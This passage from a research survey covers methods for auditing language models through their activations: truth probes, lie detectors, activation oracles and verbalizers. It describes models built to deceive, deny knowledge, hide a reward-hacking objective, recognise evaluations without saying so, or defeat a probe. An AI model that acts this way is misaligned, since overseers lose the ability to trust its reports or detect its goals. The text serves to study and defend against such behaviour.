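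Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that probes for properties other than truth can also minimize the loss. For any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as having an even number of letters, *h* is 1 if a question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. A probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has zero loss, because its two probabilities always add to 1 and one of them is always 0. They also proved that any probe can be changed to give any chosen set of answers with the same loss, after a small correction to the formula.

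A linear probe may not be able to compute a given *h*, so the theorems leave open what CCS finds in practice. Farquhar and colleagues tested this mainly on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and compared CCS with two standard ways of finding structure in unlabeled data, principal component analysis and clustering:

- They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. All the methods fell to chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. The two standard methods detected the added word instead, and so did many of the CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy.
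- They added a character's opinion to each prompt, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment of the review.
- They told the model that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies, without stating an opinion on the text in question. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for companies, though they were accurate on other topics. The other methods mostly stayed accurate.

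The second result has another explanation, which the paper acknowledges. The probe may only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end of the prompt matches the one in Alice's opinion.

Because the loss does not single out one feature, the probe finds whichever stands out in the activations. Principal component analysis ignores consistency and picks the direction that best summarizes the differences between paired texts, yet its predictions were similar to those of CCS. In Burns and colleagues' own experiments, it was almost as accurate (70.1% against 71.2%). The feature that compresses the activations most need not be the truth, as "Banana" and "Shed" show. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the texts, and that CCS then relies on knowledge being the next most prominent.

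Farquhar and colleagues summarize a 2023 paper in which Levinstein and Herrmann found that CCS sometimes learns features unrelated to truth, and argued that consistency alone can't guarantee that a probe has found truth. Requiring the probe to obey more rules of logic might exclude features that track random words, but the beliefs of a political group or a fictional character can be consistent too. Representing such beliefs helps a language model predict text. Removing the labels therefore brings back something like the human simulator, except that the decoder might now report anyone's beliefs.

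### Models built to give wrong answers

It is hard to test whether a probe detects the answer a model has computed or the answer it will output unless the two differ in a known way. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to give correct answers when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and systematically wrong ones when "Bob" does. They used eight base models and 12 datasets to make 96 quirky models.

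Bob's mistakes follow a rule. On addition problems, he accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he would accept 12 + 35 = 57. He judges reviews by looking for words from a list of positive words. Each dataset also has a measure of difficulty, such as the size of the smaller number in a sum. Mallen and colleagues called the lowest quarter of examples easy and the highest quarter hard.

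The main experiment trained linear probes only on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. The score was the chance that a probe rates a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes trained to predict Bob's answers scored 0.53 on the truth in Bob's prompts. Probes trained and tested on Alice's correct answers scored 0.87. The best probe in the main experiment scored 0.79, which recovers 75% of the gap between those two scores. Without the shift from easy to hard questions, the best method recovered 89%.

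For Alice, the correct answer and the model's output are the same, so the labels did not determine which of the two a probe would learn. Probes on middle layers usually still gave the correct answer for Bob, while probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer whose probe did nearly as well as the best layer's probe, comparing them only on data like the training data. This rule resembles the proposal to penalize late variables, and it helped in this case.

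CCS recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions but only 15% when trained on all the questions, even though its supposed advantage was that it could use unlabeled questions. Usefully, it rarely followed the model's output. Probes trained on labels were more accurate but less predictable.

Mallen and colleagues also used the same probes to detect when the model's answers were untrustworthy. They recorded the usual pattern of probe outputs across layers on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far each new case departed from it. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with a score of about 0.95, without any examples of Bob's behavior.

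The results are encouraging for direct reporting, but the test is easier than the vault. The models probably learned most of the correct answers before they learned Bob's rules. The questions also use ordinary human concepts that a linear probe may be able to read, whereas the counterexample to the complexity penalty needs a network whose concepts are far from human ones. And the alternative decoder reports the model's output, not what a person would believe. Even within this setting, the best method's recovery fell from 76% to 69% when Mallen and colleagues updated all the models' weights instead of a small set of added ones.

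### Truth probes in 2025 and 2026

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports worse transfer to harder cases than earlier work did. Its probes trained on simple factual statements work well on other simple factual statements but poorly on harder ones, with every prompt tried. One of the harder tasks involves counting within lists of cities. Even probes trained on that task score only about 0.8, compared with almost 1.0 on a simpler task, and most of the drop appears with lists of just three cities. So some of the poor transfer may occur because the model hasn't worked out the answer, or doesn't store it in a form that a linear probe can read, rather than because the probe learned the wrong concept.

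Studies also disagree about how well whole models trained on easy examples do on hard ones. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) describes some studies in which easy training data worked almost as well as hard data on hard tests, and others in which hard data worked better. It attributes some of the uncertainty to crude divisions between easy and hard. These studies suggest that success on one easy-to-hard split is weak evidence about another, though they don't concern probes.

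Probes also do worse when a model's deception comes from training instead of an instruction. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) compared four lie detectors, two of which use activations. Across 31 models told to lie, ranging from 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. Cooney then tested them on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, which the models' written reasoning revealed. The detectors based on activations or output probabilities did much worse. Only a judge that read the written reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had chosen beliefs that were readable there. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

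A developer could also train a model to defeat a particular probe. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) includes such a model, and recommends combining its method for reading withheld knowledge with other checks in an audit. The evidence so far is that truth probes can recover facts a model doesn't state, but nobody can yet use a probe's performance on easy, labeled cases to predict when it will fail.

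### What the labels measure

V-information, code length and the structure function all treat the labels as correct. If people supplied the labels, the score measures how easily a decoder can extract people's answers. Suppose people mislabel 10% of cases, with both kinds of mistake equally common. One network's activation is a single bit that always equals the truth, and another's is a single bit that always equals what people believe. On the human labels, the first network has about 0.53 bits of V-information and the second has 1 bit, so the network that reproduces human mistakes scores higher than the one that is always right.

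Labels can instead come from the model's own behavior. In a study of lie detection, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise gets right. These labels are closer to what the model represents as true. But they would never mark a model as lying if it gave the same false answer in every situation, which is when an auditor would most need a probe.

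Farquhar and colleagues point out that no well-defined procedure exists for establishing what a model knows, as opposed to what we know or what we think it knows. Christiano and colleagues don't define knowledge formally either, but they list signs of it that don't depend on anyone's opinion of the particular case. One sign is that some feature of the network's computation reliably tracks a fact and improves the network's predictions by doing so. In the vault example, the predictor would get the video wrong if it didn't represent the tampering. Researchers can test for this sign with interventions, but not by getting a better score on human labels.

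For practical use, Christiano and colleagues recommend training many reporters with different penalties and data, and treating an action as dangerous if any of them reports tampering. A reporter that raises an alarm where a person would have seen nothing wrong is probably not simulating a person. This reasoning fails if training rewards reporters for raising alarms or for disagreeing with each other. The recommendation also gives an auditor a reason to keep every decoder that fits the labels well, instead of only the one with the shortest code, and to examine the cases where they disagree.

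## Language models as decoders, and what audits have found

A probe can only predict the labels it was trained on, so an auditor who doesn't know what a model is hiding doesn't know which probe to train. A verbalizer is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and describes them in words, so an auditor can ask it an open question, such as what goal the other model is pursuing. But a verbalizer makes the capacity problem far worse, because it has billions of parameters and information from its own training.

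### How a verbalizer reads activations

Researchers insert an activation from the target model (the model under study) by putting a placeholder token in the verbalizer's prompt and changing the vector that the verbalizer computes for that token.

The simplest method, Patchscopes, uses an ordinary language model without further training, but its results depend heavily on the prompt. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) inserted activations from scientific documents into a small Qwen model. A prompt asking for the document's topic produced a reply that the document was empty, but a prompt containing the start of an abstract to continue produced text containing information about the topic.

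LatentQA, a method from 2024, trains the verbalizer. According to Barez and colleagues, a commercial language model writes prompts that give the target model some attribute, such as a persona, along with questions and answers about that attribute. The verbalizer then learns to answer the questions from the target's activations.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalizers on a wider range of tasks. Each oracle is a copy of the target model with a small set of additional trainable weights, called an adapter. Its prompt might contain three placeholders and the question "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the second layer, the method adds the activation *v* to the placeholder's vector *h*, rescaled to the same length:

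h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The oracle receives the activation's direction but not its length. Its training data consisted of about a million examples from LatentQA's questions, seven yes-or-no classification tasks, and a task of predicting up to 20 tokens before or after the position the activations came from. The prediction task needs no labels, so any text can supply examples.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, dispense with questions altogether. Their verbalizer describes an activation in under 500 tokens, and another model, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from the description:

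1. Claude Opus 4.5 summarizes snippets of text. The verbalizer learns to produce each summary from the activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse.
2. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that let the reconstructor recover the activation with a small squared error.
3. Meanwhile, the reconstructor keeps learning from the verbalizer's latest descriptions.

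The reconstructions account for 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations after the first step, and for 60% to 80% by the end. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French hardly affected the reconstructions, so they don't seem to depend on a code hidden in the wording. But the reward doesn't require the descriptions to be true, and they contain false claims about the input text at a substantial rate, which didn't fall during training. Claims about the general theme are more reliable than specific details, and a claim that recurs at neighboring tokens is more likely to be true.

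### Does a verbalizer need the activations?

Hewitt and Liang worried about what a probe could learn by itself, even though their linear probe had only about 46,000 parameters and no prior knowledge. A verbalizer already has extensive knowledge before it receives any activations. It could also use text inversion, which means recovering the input text from the activations, and then answer as any reader of that text would. The short program described earlier, which searches for a network's input, was only a theoretical possibility, but a verbalizer may be able to do something similar in practice. Its correct answers would then show only that the activations retain the input.

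Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this on six sets of questions from earlier studies, such as which currency a country uses. "Privileged" information is what an observer can learn from a model's internal states but not from its inputs and outputs. Their baseline was a language model that saw the input text and the question but no activations. These are the average accuracies when the target and the verbalizer were both versions of the same model:

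| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| LatentQA verbalizer | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |

Neither method beat the baseline, so success on these questions is no evidence that a verbalizer extracts any information beyond the input. Li and colleagues also trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from one layer's activations, then gave the reconstruction to an ordinary Llama model, which also averaged 0.64. This shows that the activations contain enough of the text to explain the verbalizers' scores, though it doesn't prove that verbalizers reconstruct the text.

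The next experiment used facts that a verbalizer could not have learned in its own training. Li and colleagues invented people with six attributes, such as a country of origin and a favorite food, and fine-tuned the target model on their biographies. In one version, the attributes fitted the stereotypes that the names suggest. The LatentQA verbalizer named the right country 72% of the time, against 36% for the text-only baseline, which looks like evidence of privileged information. But its accuracy fell to 3% when they shuffled the attributes among the people, and to zero when they made up both the names and the attributes. With the shuffled data, the verbalizer's answers matched the stereotypes better than they matched what the target had learned.

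Li and colleagues then trained the verbalizer on the invented facts too, using a version of the facts with at most 10 possible answers per attribute. Its accuracy averaged 0.24 when the target had also been trained on the facts and 0.27 when it had not. In both cases, the verbalizer's answers apparently came from its own training or from guessing among the possible answers.

### Later tests

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the shuffled test with 100 invented people and their more broadly trained oracles. The oracles had not been trained on the facts, and the target's prompt contained only a name. For the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with all the training data. For Claude Haiku 3.5, it was 35%. Shuffling makes the names nearly useless as clues, so some of the information must have come from the activations. The targets themselves answered over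 80% of open questions about these people correctly, so the oracles missed most of the facts that the targets could produce. But the targets were near chance on yes-or-no versions of the same questions, which suggests that the facts were not firmly encoded.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to make text inversion less useful to the oracle. They split a model's written reasoning in two and had another language model write questions about the second part. The questions were meant to be hard to answer from the first part's text but answerable from its activations. Training on these questions, along with other changes, raised the oracle's score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where zero is chance.

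One of their tasks is to explain why a model is about to abandon its current line of reasoning. The original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 when given the activation from only the last token. Given activations from the last 50 tokens, it scored 2.10, more than the same model scored when it read the full text. That comparison is better evidence of privileged information than a high score on a question that can be answered from the text, although 2.10 is a poor score. On narrow classification tasks, even oracles trained specifically for them did not beat linear probes.

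A wrong or missing answer is also hard to interpret. On a task of detecting flattery, the original oracle's accuracy was 50% because it tended to answer "no" to everything. But it gave "yes" a higher probability in a true case than in a false one 83% of the time, so the information was there. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether a concept is present in an activation from whether an oracle can put it into words.

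### What a verbalizer costs in bits

In Voita and Titov's setup, the length of Alice's message includes the bits needed to convey any decoder that Bob doesn't already have. A verbalizer that both of them have before Alice sees the labels adds no bits, however large it is, but one that she trains for the audit can add a very large number. The oracle in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) adds a rank-16 adapter to a model with 27 billion parameters. Rank 16 means that the adapter changes each weight matrix by the product of two thin matrices, one with 16 columns and the other with 16 rows. On the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, such an adapter would contain about 42 million numbers, or about 290 million bits at 7 bits each.

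No audit of a few hundred facts could save enough bits to offset the adapter's description length, so the adapter has to be fixed in advance. The adapter in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* met this requirement because it was trained without any of the paper's monitoring data. If the adapter isn't fixed in advance, an auditor can use an online code, which accounts for training by including the errors on early labels in the code length.

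Later choices also add bits. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions for each secret and kept the one that did better on validation prompts, which adds 1 bit. Picking the best of 1,000 wordings would add about 10.

When a verbalizer starts from the audited model's own weights, those weights add nothing to the description length because Bob already has them. But they may contain the hidden fact, so a correct answer shows that the fact is somewhere in the model, not necessarily in the activation. Karvonen and colleagues avoided this problem by training each oracle on the original model and applying it to fine-tuned copies.

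Unlike code length, conditional V-information shows whether the answer came from the input text, provided that V is the set of verbalizers and the text is the baseline. Both decoders then get the text, and only one also gets the activations. Li and colleagues made a similar comparison, but gave one decoder only the text and the other only the activations. The measure is useful only because a verbalizer can't compute the activations from the text. An unlimited decoder that had the target model could, so it would gain nothing from being given them.

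Li, Karvonen, Bauer and their colleagues report accuracies and scores rather than bits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues come closer to V-information when they choose how strongly to insert an activation. They train the verbalizer once on correct summaries and once on randomized ones, and look for the strength that gives the largest difference in final loss. If the randomized summaries are real ones in shuffled order, the verbalizer can learn from them only what summaries are like in general, so the difference approximates the activation's V-information about the summary. But they use this difference to tune the insertion strength, and it doesn't condition on the text.

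### Audits with a planted secret

Audits are easiest to score when researchers have planted the hidden fact. Karvonen and colleagues used three kinds of secret-keeping models from an earlier study. Twenty "Taboo" models each give hints about a secret word but never say it. The second kind acts on an assumption about the user's gender but denies making the assumption, and the third follows an encoded instruction without revealing it. The baselines were the best of five tools that read the model's internals and the best of five that use only its inputs and outputs.

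The oracle identified 21% of the Taboo words and 59% of the encoded instructions, compared with 4% and 52% for the best other internal tool. It also beat the other internal tools on gender. The best method without access to internals was to have the model complete a message that began with words like "The secret is". The oracle matched or beat this method on two of the three tasks, but did worse on the third, where the auditor would have been better off without the activations.

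Requiring sampled answers to agree makes them more reliable. On the Taboo task, Bauer and colleagues' oracle got 46.6% of words right from a single token. When they sampled 10 answers and kept an answer only if at least eight agreed on it, 94.3% of the kept answers were right, but only 19.4% of cases reached that level of agreement.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective. The model's training data included documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal that it did so. An AI agent investigated the model with various combinations of tools, and it succeeded if its report established that the model knew about the biases as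 a documented phenomenon.

In an earlier human audit of such a model, the team that could only query the model failed to find its objective, according to the March 2025 issue of *AI Safety at the Frontier*. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026) reports that in the 2026 audit, agents with the verbalizer but no access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, four to five times the rate of the baselines. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. When agents could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, search alone worked well and the verbalizer added nothing. When they could also search the later training data, they mostly searched the later data, and the verbalizer raised their success rate.

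Two features of the design weaken the result as evidence about activations. The verbalizer started from the audited model's weights, which had already been trained on the invented documents. Feeding it activations from a model not trained on those documents would show how much it reports from its own weights. The researchers had also added a clause to the grading rules that credits evidence from the model's internals, because the older rules gave such reports too little credit. The change is reasonable, but it favors agents with tools for reading internals. The result also depended on the layer, since verbalizers trained on a later layer described individual biases but never reward models.

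In most real audits, nobody knows the right answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether their verbalizer's reports changed as expected. Reports that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested became less frequent when the researchers made test prompts more realistic, and more frequent when they pushed the model's activations toward the idea of being tested. These reports appeared in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never wrote down any suspicion. But in a blackmail test, the verbalizer found less suspicion than the model had openly expressed, partly because it read only 50 tokens of each response.

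*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) trains a model to be aware of evaluation without verbalizing it, so that the right answer is known. It asks an activation oracle whether the model believes it is in evaluation or deployment, and averages the results over both orders of "evaluation" and "deployment" because the oracle may favor whichever word comes last.

### Probes for deception and cheating

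A probe can't answer open questions, but it has less capacity to produce an answer that doesn't come from the network's activations. The evidence on detecting deception is mixed. In Cooney's tests, activation-based detectors did much worse on models trained to hold hidden beliefs than on models told to lie. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when models exploit flaws in how a task is scored, and describes probes that detect it. Reward hacking is a narrower target than deception, because a model can cheat without lying about it.

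Single neurons have even shorter descriptions. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons picked without any training usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labels, but better than keyword search. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in fine-tuned models. Identifying one of the roughly 459,000 candidate neurons in Llama-3.1-8B takes 19 bits, compared with 290 million for the adapter. The J++ lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) use in *Circuits Updates* to read out concepts from intermediate layers, has one linear map per layer, so its description length falls between these two.

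Developers already rely on such tools to some extent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their verbalizer in Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey explained that Anthropic's interpretability team was moving toward near-term safety work, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that monitor activations directly.

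### An audit worked through

Suppose a developer invents 200 people, assigns each at random to one of eight employers, trains model X on the assignments and teaches it to deny knowing them. The auditor has an oracle that was finished before the assignments were made. For each person, X reads a sentence containing only the name, and the oracle gives each employer a probability. Without the activations, a label takes 3 bits, or 600 bits for all 200. The other numbers are invented too:

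| Measurement (bits per label) | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Cost with the text only | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Cost with the text and the activations | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| Saving from the activations | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Saving when the model has just read the employer's name | 2.7 | 1.4 |

In this positive result, the activations shorten the code for X from 600 bits to 480. If the auditor picked the best of 16 wordings and 32 layers, specifying that choice takes 9 bits, so the net saving is 111 bits. By Blier and Ollivier's counting argument, the probability of such a saving is at most 2⁻¹¹¹ if the assignments are random and unrelated to the activations. The size of the effect is less certain. If the saving varies between people with a standard deviation of 1.5 bits, the 95% interval for the average saving per person is about 0.4 to 0.8 bits.

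The auditor could write: "X's activations contain information about the employers that is not in the prompt, and our oracle extracts about 0.6 of the 3 bits per person." The result does not show that X uses the information, or that the oracle's answer about any one person is right. The auditor should also run the oracle on the original model, which never saw the assignments. Any real saving on that model would mean the assignments had leaked into the oracle or the prompts.

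If the auditor had instead trained a decoder on the same 200 labels, an online code would have included the extra bits needed to encode labels while the decoder was still learning. Suppose the first 25 labels take 3 bits each, the next 25 take 2.9, the next 50 take 2.6 and the last 100 take 2.1. The total is about 488 bits, a saving of 112. Applying the final rate of 2.1 bits to all 200 labels would overstate the saving as 180 bits.

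If the description length had stayed at 3 bits, the auditor could conclude only that this oracle extracted nothing with these questions and layers. How strongly that suggests the model has no secret depends on how often the oracle finds secrets that are there, which the auditor can estimate by planting similar secrets in copies of the model. Suppose the auditor initially gave a model a 20% chance of hiding something, and the oracle never raises false alarms. If the oracle finds 60% of planted secrets, finding nothing lowers that chance to 9%. If it finds 21%, as Karvonen and colleagues' oracle did with the Taboo words, the chance falls only to about 16%.

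Model Y had the same training on the employers, but the oracle saves only 0.3 bits per label. The oracle may be worse at reading Y, so this result doesn't show that Y encodes the employers half as well. When Li and colleagues trained a Ministral verbalizer to read Llama's activations, its accuracy was at most 0.20 on any of the six sets of questions, while a Llama verbalizer scored between 0.41 and 0.84.

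The last row of the table checks for this. Each model processes a sentence that states the person's employer, and the oracle has to name the employer from the activations alone. It recovers 2.7 bits from X and 1.4 from Y. The original savings are 22% of that figure for X and 21% for Y. The auditor could therefore write that the oracle extracts more from X, but not that X encodes the employers more plainly. Even the adjusted comparison assumes that the oracle recovers a fact learned in training about as well as one stated in the prompt. The auditor could test this assumption by planting other known facts in both models.
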